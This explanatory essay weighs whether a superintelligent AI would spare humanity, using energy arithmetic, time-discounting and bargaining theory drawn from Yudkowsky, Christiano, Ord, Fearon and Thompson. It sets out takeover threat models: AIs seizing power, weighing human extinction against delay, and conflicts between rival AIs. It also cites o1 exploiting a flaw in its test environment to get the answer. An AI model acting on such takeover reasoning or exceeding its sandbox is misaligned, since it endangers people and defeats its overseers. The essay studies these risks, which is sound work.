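Sunlight spreads in all directions, and Earth catches only what falls on its disc. For a planet of radius R at distance d from the Sun, that share is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

Earth intercepts roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, given its radius of about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun of about 150 billion metres. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the Sun's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. If each human body uses 100 watts, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts to stay alive.

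| What an AI might leave to humans | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Enough energy for eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| All the power humanity controls today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 parts in 10¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ |

The first row is a bare minimum, since crops turn only a small part of the sunlight they receive into food, and people also need a tolerable climate. But even the figure in the last row is tiny.

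TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports a speech in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber drew an optimistic conclusion from such figures. He expects AIs to realise that most resources lie in space and to expand where humans cannot follow. Zeljko Svedic's point that computers can work in places where people die supports this view.

Even an AI that wasn't kind might have reason to leave Earth's sunlight to humans. If taking it would add only one part in 2.2 billion to the AI's energy supply, a little human resistance or a few damaged machines might outweigh the gain.

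### Two economies drifting apart

An online essay, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, describes how humans and a superintelligence might come to live apart. At first, money, talent and computers flow towards the AI. Its dealings then become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, and it begins to want things that people have no use for and, according to the essay, wouldn't understand. The AI moves its machines to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids. People go on farming, making things and caring for one another, and their descendants might feel as if the superintelligence had never existed.

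According to the essay, forcing the AI to stay in the human economy may be the greatest danger, because the AI would then have to compete for the resources that humans value.

Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that an AI starting on Earth would find Earth's resources easier to reach than those in space, and that people's more refined wants have always required a lot of farming and mining. This seems right, since even an AI that wants something completely alien may need copper to make it.

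The author replied that reaching the resources in space is not that much harder, and that Earth holds only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, so fighting over it would be like fighting over one grain of sand on a beach. But this comparison works only if taking Earth's resources requires a fight, and a sufficiently powerful AI might meet little resistance. It also fails if the AI wants all the resources in the solar system.

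The essay accepts that the two economies might not separate if the AI ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives, if humans held something irreplaceable, or if the AI's goals specifically required things that humans value. It treats all three as unlikely. The first is hard to dismiss, though, because any AI built in the near future will start out dependent on human power stations and chip factories. In reply to another reader, the author conceded that separation is a possible end state and that the transition to it would be extremely dangerous. The author even concluded that it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all.

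### Why a small cost may go unpaid

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it takes few resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they give the example of keeping forty-one stones in your house. This would be easy, but hardly anyone does it because hardly anyone has a reason to. Most people also don't spare the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed.

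In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight, one part in 2.2 billion, to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. He argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Billionaires do give away far more than that, but to causes they have some interest in, and Yudkowsky's point is only that having a large fortune doesn't create that interest.

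Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can use both the Sun and the living things on Earth. An indifferent AI would consider only whether it could get more energy from the biosphere than it spent extracting it, which is the same condition as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

An AI that left Earth would still have reason to use the Sun. The next nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away, and *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. So AIs and humans may live in different places but still both need the Sun, whether to power solar panels near Mercury or to grow wheat in Ukraine.

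An AI that wanted most of the Sun's output could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. At half Earth's distance, they would complete an orbit in about 129 days, so a fixed gap between them would soon stop lining up with Earth. The collectors would instead have to turn aside as they passed between Earth and the Sun. They would also give off heat. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Combined with ordinary sunlight, that would make Earth too hot for people to survive. If Anyone Builds It concludes that an AI could probably preserve Earth, but would have to use some resources to do so.

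### Could humans pay for the sunlight?

People might hope to trade their labour for the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky works through a case in which each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, one country needs 26 hours and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours.

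The calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other country's land. Suppose an AI could use Earth's sunlight to make goods it valued at 100, while humans could use the same sunlight to make goods the AI valued at 5. The AI would gain more from trading with humans than from ignoring them, but it would gain the most from taking the sunlight. Similarly, after cars spread, many horses' work was no longer worth the hay they ate, even though they could still pull carts.

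This is a good reply to the view that the economics of trade alone would protect people. It doesn't settle whether taking the sunlight would have other drawbacks for an AI, or whether every AI would want so much.

Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for AIs that want only a few gigawatts. If an AI went off to the woods with a small solar panel, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He thinks the most profitable AIs will be persistent, and cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 as an example. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer.

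That example shows persistence at a task, which isn't the same as wanting unlimited resources. The model had nothing left to do once it had the answer. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require every AI to want all of the Sun's energy. If nine out of ten wanted very little, the tenth could still build the swarm unless the others or humans stopped it.

### What an AI would gain by killing everyone

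A commenter on Soares's essay accepts that AI could kill billions of people but disputes Soares's explanation. Later commenters call him Paul, and he is apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

He argued that even a very weak preference about humans would matter more than such a small amount of resources. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, respecting gods that most of them don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. An AI might have equally varied preferences, and the civilisation that created it would be an obvious subject for one.

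He considered the Sun less important than the speed of growth on Earth. Soares estimated roughly, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, so burning the whole biosphere would save an AI about ten days of collecting sunlight on Earth. Building factories as fast as possible, with no regard for the climate, might save it more time. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates a delay of probably less than a month, and describes this delay as the main disadvantage of sparing people.

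### The price of a month

Delay has a cost even for an AI with billions of years ahead of it, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. According to Ord, a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but none beyond that. Measured against the galaxies, this limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about

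3 / 16.5 billion,

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | less than a hundredth |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | a quarter |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 |
| One million years | 1 part in 5,000 | about 3 million |

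The loss from a month's delay therefore falls within Christiano's range, and even a year's delay would lose less than a billionth of the reachable resources. These proportions hardly change for slower spacecraft, as long as they travel at more than about 2% of the speed of light. Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard theory predicts. If it doesn't, the losses would need to be recalculated.

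An AI that never planned to leave the solar system would lose a similar fraction of its resources by waiting a month. The Sun will shine steadily for about another 5 billion years, and a month is one part in 60 billion of that.

Ord argues that a civilisation planning to settle other galaxies has little reason to hurry. A year's delay is worth it if it makes the spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster, or the whole venture that much more likely to succeed. By the same reasoning, an AI should accept a month's delay if sparing humans makes its plans safer by more than one part in 60 billion, for instance because it might one day meet someone who disapproves of exterminating people. But if living humans add more risk than sparing them removes, perhaps because they could build a rival, the same reasoning gives the AI a reason not to spare them.

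### How slight can the concern be?

An AI with "slight concern" for humans might be willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has, or it might value human survival as much as some fixed quantity of resources, such as one extra star. That fixed quantity is negligible compared with billions of galaxies.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrates this with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, unless they like variety, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans, all else being equal, but would still rather have an extra quarter of a galaxy than humans.

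Suppose an AI's success grows in proportion to the number of stars it has, and a galaxy contains 100 billion stars. The AI would then lose about 25 billion stars by delaying a month, while leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of one star.

| The AI values human survival as much as | Leaves Earth its sunlight | Accepts a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
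| One extra star | Yes | No |
| One extra galaxy | Yes | Yes |
| A billionth of all it could reach (20 galaxies) | Yes | Yes |

The AI in the second row would readily leave a gap in its swarm, but it wouldn't wait even a thousandth of a second for people to get out of the way, because each second of delay loses it nearly 10,000 stars. So the $77 comparison probably focuses on the wrong loss. An AI with ambitions beyond the solar system could easily spare the sunlight, and its haste would be the greater danger.

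The result changes if the AI's goal is satiable. If a thousand galaxies are enough for nearly everything the AI wants, losing a quarter of one out of 20 billion barely affects it, and even a very slight concern for humans could outweigh the loss. The author told the commenter that the notes referred to the first kind of concern, a willingness to accept small losses in the decisions the AI actually faces. People often have this kind of concern. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they thought a galaxy could hold far more happy lives. Whether training tends to give AIs the same attitude is an open question, and nobody in the exchange had much evidence about it.

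An AI's concern for humans might also lead to bad outcomes. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* compares it to people's concern for nature. Many people want to preserve wildlife, but given the power, they might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly change them to suit its other preferences. It might permanently keep humanity's values as they were in the 2020s, or save matter by scanning people's brains and running them as software. It might also count all animals nearly equally and build an ideal habitat for nematode worms.

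These examples seem a fair warning about an AI that wants the world to contain humans. They apply less to an AI that dislikes interfering with creatures that already exist. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture may well pick up this respect for boundaries. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, and it would treat a planet of intelligent octopuses the same way it treats humans. It would have no ideal human in mind to turn people into. But for humans to be safe, it would also need to see overheating their planet as interference, not just as a side effect of building factories.

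*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough estimates of how likely humans are to survive if AIs have already seized power against their developers' wishes. The author puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would be enough at 80%, which makes the chance of both about 70%. After allowing for other causes of death, such as the takeover itself, the author expects about half of humanity to die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are best read as one person's opinion.

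### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if somebody else rewarded it for doing so. In Christiano's example, people who kept control of their own AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation.

Let p be the probability it gives to being tested in this way, and g the reward, as a share of everything it could otherwise gain. Sparing humans at the price of a month's delay is then worth it if

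p × g > 1 / 60 billion.

A one in a billion chance of a reward worth 10% would be enough, because its expected value is 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰, about six times the amount given up for that chance.

The low threshold makes this argument hard to dismiss but also hard to rely on, because at such small probabilities an AI could just as easily imagine someone who rewards it for killing humans or for painting the Moon. The argument therefore depends on having a reason to think that rewards for kindness are more likely than these others. One possible reason is that any civilisation able to offer rewards probably itself wanted to survive and would sympathise with others that want the same.

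Soares finds some of these arguments confused, although he accepts that an AI might sell records of people's brains to aliens who wanted them. That wouldn't help people much in the meantime, because storing a record of a brain takes far fewer resources than keeping a person fed, and a buyer might be satisfied with the record.

### Before an AI can use the abundance

The abundance argument is weakest when an AI is new, because the large numbers all describe resources it could use only later. An AI that depends on human power stations has access to only a very small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it wanted 6 trillion watts, it would need half of all the power humanity controls. Once it had a Dyson swarm, the same 6 trillion watts would be about one part in 70 trillion of its supply.

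On the other hand, an AI at this stage needs people. It can't run a chip factory without engineers or repair a power line without crews, so killing them would reduce its prospects by far more than a billionth. This protection lasts until robots can do the work. The most dangerous period may come just after that, when the AI no longer needs human labour but still gets everything it uses from Earth.

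Heat could quickly make that period a problem. Suppose that robots built an industry on Earth that started with humanity's present 12 trillion watts and doubled every month. After ten months it would give off about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a tenth of the energy that Earth absorbs from the Sun. That alone would warm the planet by six or seven degrees Celsius, before any further effects such as melting ice. Three or four months later, the industry would produce as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight. A year or two of such growth would lead to the outcome described in If Anyone Builds It, in which an AI boils the oceans to cool its computers.

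An AI could avoid this by moving its growth into space early, which would delay it by about a month. But one reader of the separation essay doubted that people would survive while the AI was still learning what it needed. The reader thought it might block the sunlight for a year or ten to increase its computing power, and only then know how to do without other planets' biospheres.

*The Limits to AIs* suggests that humans and machines might share Earth for a time. It compares this to the treeline on a mountain, where two kinds of plants that use the same sunlight live at different elevations. Solar panels work poorly in cloudy rainforests and at latitudes above about 60 degrees, so AIs might leave those places alone. But most of the world's people and farms are elsewhere, and an AI with nuclear power wouldn't need sunlight.

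### The premises that decide it

Abundance weakens an AI's reason to take from humans, but it can't give the AI a reason to hold back. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept this. They disagree about whether anything else would give it one. If the AI is in no hurry and has no competitors, a reason to hold back would need to only slightly outweigh a gain of one part in 60 billion.

An AI with competitors would give up far more by pausing to protect people than an AI on its own. Suppose that two AIs start with the same number of factories and double them every month until they have divided up all the available resources. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much as the other, so its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of all the resources, about 10 billion times what an AI on its own would lose, even though the universe is equally large in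 both cases. An AI with a rival would therefore need to care a great deal about humans to spare them, unless the two could agree to wait.

An impatient AI would face a similarly large loss. If it cared only about what it achieved in its first year, a month's delay would use up a twelfth of its time, and the galaxies it lost would not matter to it.

If a single patient AI settles in space, it is reasonable to hope that slight concern for people or a small chance of payment will protect them, provided that the concern isn't of the one-star kind. The size of the solar system offers little reassurance if many AIs race one another on Earth, even if all of them would prefer humans to live.

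## When competition for resources turns into conflict

AIs that compete for the same machines would all do better to agree on a split than to fight, because fighting uses up resources and may wreck the machines. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain why they fight, and an explanation also has to include why they failed to agree.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory of war on this point. Suppose that A and B both want the use of a data centre worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the fight costs each side 10 whoever wins. On average,

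A gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting, because B then gets between 30 and 50. The width of this range, 20, is the total cost of the fight. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, both prefer a deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

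Scarcity doesn't eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom conclude that the distribution of resources can't explain war by itself, because we also have to explain why the parties didn't settle.

Scarcity makes peace more fragile. Suppose a shortage raises the data centre's value to 1,000 while a fight still costs each side 10. Both sides then prefer a deal to fighting only if A's share is between 590 and 610. That range is 2% of the prize, compared with 20% before, so a much smaller misjudgement can put a proposed split outside it.

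Extreme scarcity can also break Fearon's assumption that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. If A and B each need 60 of the 100 to keep running, no split keeps both running, and B may prefer a 40% chance of everything to a certain 40. Hume's starving city is a case like this. Unlike people, software can be paused, so A and B could take turns running, but whichever runs first has to hand over the machine when its turn ends.

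Some goods seem impossible to divide, such as a web address that can point to only one program. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars, because rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided damaging wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two programs could likewise draw lots for the address, with a 60% chance for A, and avoid the losses from fighting. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that bargains better than fighting exist even when the prize is indivisible, and that the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

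### Rivals that misjudge each other

Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.7. Each would lose 10 by fighting, so A won't accept less than 50 and B won't accept less than 60, and they can't divide 100 between them. With losses of this size, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1.2.

Two sides that disagree about their chances of winning may be unable to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that each side has a reason to mislead the other, since looking stronger gets it a better deal. Revealing the truth may also weaken a side's position. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if his side attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by boasting, because they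 had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

Software entities could easily have the same problem. If A knows of an unpublished flaw in B's security, A can prove its strength by demonstrating the flaw, but B will then repair it.

Fearon adds that a state may fight over something minor so that others don't think it weak. Copying could strengthen this motive. If a thousand copies of one program negotiate with different rivals, every rival can infer from one copy's concession how the rest are likely to behave.

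### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose both sides agree about the odds, but A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.95 before they divide the data centre. After the rise, A could expect 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 from a fight, so it would accept no less than 85, leaving B at most 15. B fights now because it can expect 30 by doing so.

A would have been willing to promise B 35 and keep 65, since A gets only 50 on average from fighting. Both would do better under that deal than by fighting, but nobody could hold A to it once A was stronger. B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon points out that B need not expect an attack or think A especially greedy.

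With these costs, B prefers to fight if A's chance will rise above 0.8. More generally, it does so if

rise in A's chance of winning > c_A + c_B.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are what several apparently different causes of war have in common.

Fast copying could produce such shifts within days. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of all running copies, and A has 60 copies to B's 40. If A's copies double every day while B's stay at 40, A will reach the 160 copies it needs for a 0.8 chance in about a day and a half, and the 760 it needs for a 0.95 chance in less than four days. A country whose economy grew 5% a year while its rival's stood still would need about 20 years to go from 0.6 to 0.8.

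If B can copy itself just as fast, the odds stay the same. The danger is greatest when one side can reach a large supply of idle machines before the other, or discovers a design that makes each of its copies more effective.

A could reduce the danger by limiting its own growth, or by giving B two new machines for every three A keeps. Similarly, European powers that had taken territory sometimes let a rival make gains of its own. Software entities can also negotiate much faster than diplomats. But giving B resources helps only if B can use them up, or put them out of A's reach, before A grows strong enough to take them back.

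Compute is hard to bargain over because whoever gains it also gains power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. B might refuse to give up a few racks of processors for the same reason. But Fearon notes that such a dispute leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer greatly changes each side's odds of winning. A and B can divide processor time very finely and adjust the terms as they go. A chip factory, or the key that controls a whole cluster, is harder to share this way.

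Human owners may face B's choice before any software does. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers. The slower country might have a reason to attack even if the AIs in the rival countries were entirely peaceful.

### Conflict amid plenty

Two AIs with more energy and hardware than they can use might still fight because each fears the other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff to prevent this, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

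An advantage to striking first can make a stable agreement impossible. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, share a network worth 100 to whichever controls it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does. A therefore needs a share of at least 65 to prefer waiting to attacking, and B needs at least 45, for a total of 110. More energy wouldn't help, because each side wants to be safe from the other.

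Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war on its own, since European leaders had the same weapons before July 1914 and stayed at peace. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems worse. He also argues that the prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain rivals if one can eliminate the other for good in a single blow. A software entity with hidden backups is harder to eliminate, although it still needs somebody to run them. Backups could therefore make a surprise attack less tempting.

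The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagines the universe as a "dark forest", where civilisations hide from each other and destroy any they detect. No civilisation can confirm that the others are peaceful, and each knows that a weaker one might overtake it through a sudden leap in technology. Liu also assumes that matter is finite, but civilisations would fear such leaps even if it weren't. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) considers an alien AI in such a universe as a possible threat to humanity, but stresses that existential risk from AI is still science fiction.

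Some goods are valuable only in comparison with what others have. A trading program profits from being faster than its competitors, and a defence works if it is stronger than the attack. If two competing agents both double their compute, neither becomes faster or safer relative to the other. An owner can also create this problem by telling an agent to become the most popular assistant on the market. Only one assistant can hold first place, so increasing the supply of resources will not end the shortage.

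### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, who can't inspect each other's intentions, programs might be able to read each other's code. Suppose two programs share a machine, and each can either leave the other's files alone or sabotage them. Sabotage raises the attacker's payoff by 1 and lowers the victim's by 2. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a game with these payoffs.

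| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A sabotages | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by sabotaging, and the same is true for B. If they meet only once, they seem bound to end up with 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Suppose A and B each submit a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise sabotages. Each then gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program sabotages it and A gets at most 1, so neither side gains by switching. Such a pair is called a program equilibrium, and it needs no outside enforcement or future dealings. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to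 1984.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because a single added comment makes two otherwise identical programs sabotage each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that hold back from sabotage only if they can prove that the other program will hold back too. When two of these meet, a proof that both will hold back would make both do so, so the statement would be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, this is enough to make it provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their code looks different. They can't prove that a program that always sabotages will hold back, so they don't hold back against it and it gains nothing from them.

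Another approach is to simulate the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, the simulations could go on forever, with A simulating B simulating A. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates without simulating its opponent and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. If each program skips the simulation 5% of the time, the chain has about 20 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that programs of this kind respond only to how an opponent behaves, so a stray comment in its code makes no difference.

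Checking also uses compute. Each side's payoff is 1 higher under cooperation than under mutual sabotage, so a 20-step check is worthwhile only if each step lowers that payoff by less than 0.05. Fortnow (2008) models this in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* by making payoffs fall as programs take longer to decide.

Readable code might also help rivals that misjudge each other. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton study agents that can make the release of private information depend on the other side's commitments. A could then reveal the flaw in B's security only if B's code rules out using the information to get a better deal.

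### Proving which code is running

These results assume that each side sees the program the other will run. But A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, but B still has to trust the chip's maker and be sure that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Even an accurate statement covers only one machine, and A might have a hostile program on another.

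Modern AIs are also hard to interpret. Nobody can read a system's billions of parameters and prove that it will never sabotage a rival. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* relaxes the requirement that agents read each other's code by letting them see only a measure of how similar they are. This is more realistic, but an agent could still act like its rival in most situations and betray it in a crucial one.

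A and B could also merge by building a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals and then shutting themselves down. If A wanted theorems and B wanted new drugs, the successor might spend 65% of its compute on theorems and 35% on drugs. Merging before A's chance of winning rose to 0.95 would settle the earlier dispute, because there would no longer be a separate A that could demand more. But this solves the problem of broken promises only if B can verify that the successor really has both goals and that A hasn't kept a copy of itself.

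### Property and prices

Most people buy what they want instead of fighting for it, and programs could do the same. In essays published in 1988, the computer scientist Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running computer systems as markets. Programs would bid for processor time, pay rent for storage, and charge each other for services. If an hour of processing is worth 10 to one program and 4 to another, the first can buy it from the second at a price in between, and neither has to disclose how it would use the time.

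The proposal depends on the system stopping programs from overwriting each other's memory or using each other's services without permission, so that they have to pay for access. Tierra had only part of this protection. Its programs couldn't overwrite each other, but they could run each other's copying code, which allowed parasites to evolve.

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, a learning system from the 1990s, consisted of many small programs that took turns owning a puzzle, such as stacking blocks. The highest bidder paid the previous owner, made its moves and then sold the puzzle to the next bidder. Whoever owned the puzzle when it was solved collected the reward. Suppose one program buys a puzzle for 20, makes progress on it and sells it for 30 to another, which solves it and collects 50. The first program earns a profit of 10 and the second earns 20, because both helped solve the puzzle. Programs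 that lost money disappeared, while successful ones produced variants.

Baum argued that everything in the system needed an owner and that no program should be able to create money. Weak property rules spoiled cooperation. For instance, if three programs split the reward of 50 equally, a program that did nothing would still get almost 17, and programs like it would spread.

A market doesn't remove scarcity, and a program with nothing to sell may end up paused. A market also needs someone to enforce its rules. The programs in Baum's machine could not attack the system that kept the accounts. An AI that could break into the operating system would face the problem Fearon describes, in which an agreement lasts only while each side prefers it to fighting. Prices would still help such an AI find a deal but wouldn't ensure that it kept the agreement.

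### Large shared gains

Drexler also argues that the prospect of very large gains for everyone weakens the motive to seize resources from others. Suppose A and B each have 1 unit of resources, and technology will multiply the total. They can share the result equally, or A can try to seize it all and be left with its original unit if it fails. The table shows how likely A must be to succeed for the attempt to be worthwhile. The last column assumes that A values every tenfold increase in resources equally.

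| Growth in total resources | A's success grows in proportion | Each tenfold increase counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 50% |
| 10 times | 47% | 77% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 91% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 95% |

If A's goal is of the second kind, growth makes it very cautious. Half of a thousandfold gain already gives A most of the value it could get, and trying to take the rest would put that at risk.

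Drexler's argument is weak for an agent whose success grows in proportion to its resources, since that agent would gamble whenever its odds were better than even. It also doesn't apply to first place or security, which don't grow. The argument also requires that the gains be shared as promised. Technology that multiplies resources a thousand times may shift power quickly while they are growing, and B might fight early because it doubts that A will share later. The argument works best if both sides get their share in small steps as the total grows.

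### Taxing instead of seizing

A much stronger AI could take what it wanted without a fight. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that even then it would often leave people with something. The paper considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and wants the zinc they own to make paperclips.

If humans can punish theft and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of the zinc to keep them from leaving. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people who lose everything stop producing.

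Suppose the AI can take 100 this year and 10 in every later year, or 40 every year. If it values next year's zinc at d times this year's, taking the smaller amount is better when

40 / (1 − d) ≥ 100 + 10d / (1 − d),

which means d must be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass such a test easily, since it can be backed up and has a long future. He warns that developers who make AIs short-sighted for the sake of safety might make a powerful one more destructive.

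In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if all three conditions hold: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

These results depend on humans being the best available producers. Thompson defends this assumption by saying that a superintelligence would have better uses for its own processing power than making zinc. But if robots on the same land could produce 60 a year for the AI, seizing everything would bring it 100 now and 60 every year after, which is better than 40 a year no matter how patient it is. A more patient AI would then have more reason to seize everything. The humans' threat to stop producing also fails if the AI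 can force them to work. Thompson accepts that slavery fits his model, and says only that a patient owner would avoid needless cruelty.

Weaker software might have less protection than people do. A conqueror who wants a human engineer's skills has to keep the engineer alive and reasonably willing to work. An AI that seizes a rival's file can run copies of it, alter them if they refuse to work, and delete the original. It has no reason to leave the original owner any income unless that owner contributes something the file doesn't contain.

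### Coexistence in nature

A more general argument for optimism is that powerful creatures with different aims rarely wipe each other out. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore most plankton. On this view, AIs would also tend towards mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, with each other and with humans. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also to trade with it or avoid it.

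The examples show that a difference in power needn't lead to extermination. But counting pairs of species is misleading, because most pairs need few of the same resources. Forest animals on land that people want to farm are a closer comparison, and people have often destroyed them without hostility. The count also leaves out rivals that disappeared long ago.

Greater ability may not make every option easier to the same extent either. An AI has to use resources every year to avoid a rival, but only once to remove it. If avoiding the rival takes 1 unit of resources a year and removing it takes 10, removal uses less in total after ten years, and a long-lived AI can easily wait that long. Retaliation or a failed attack could greatly increase the attacker's losses, which is probably why rival gangs and companies often divide a market instead of trying to destroy each other.

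In the Avida experiments, moderate scarcity led programs to specialise in different resources, which is a way of avoiding competition. Two copies of one AI can't easily do this, because they run on the same hardware and are good at the same work. However, they are better able than any other pair to use Tennenholtz's method, if each can confirm that the other is still an exact copy.
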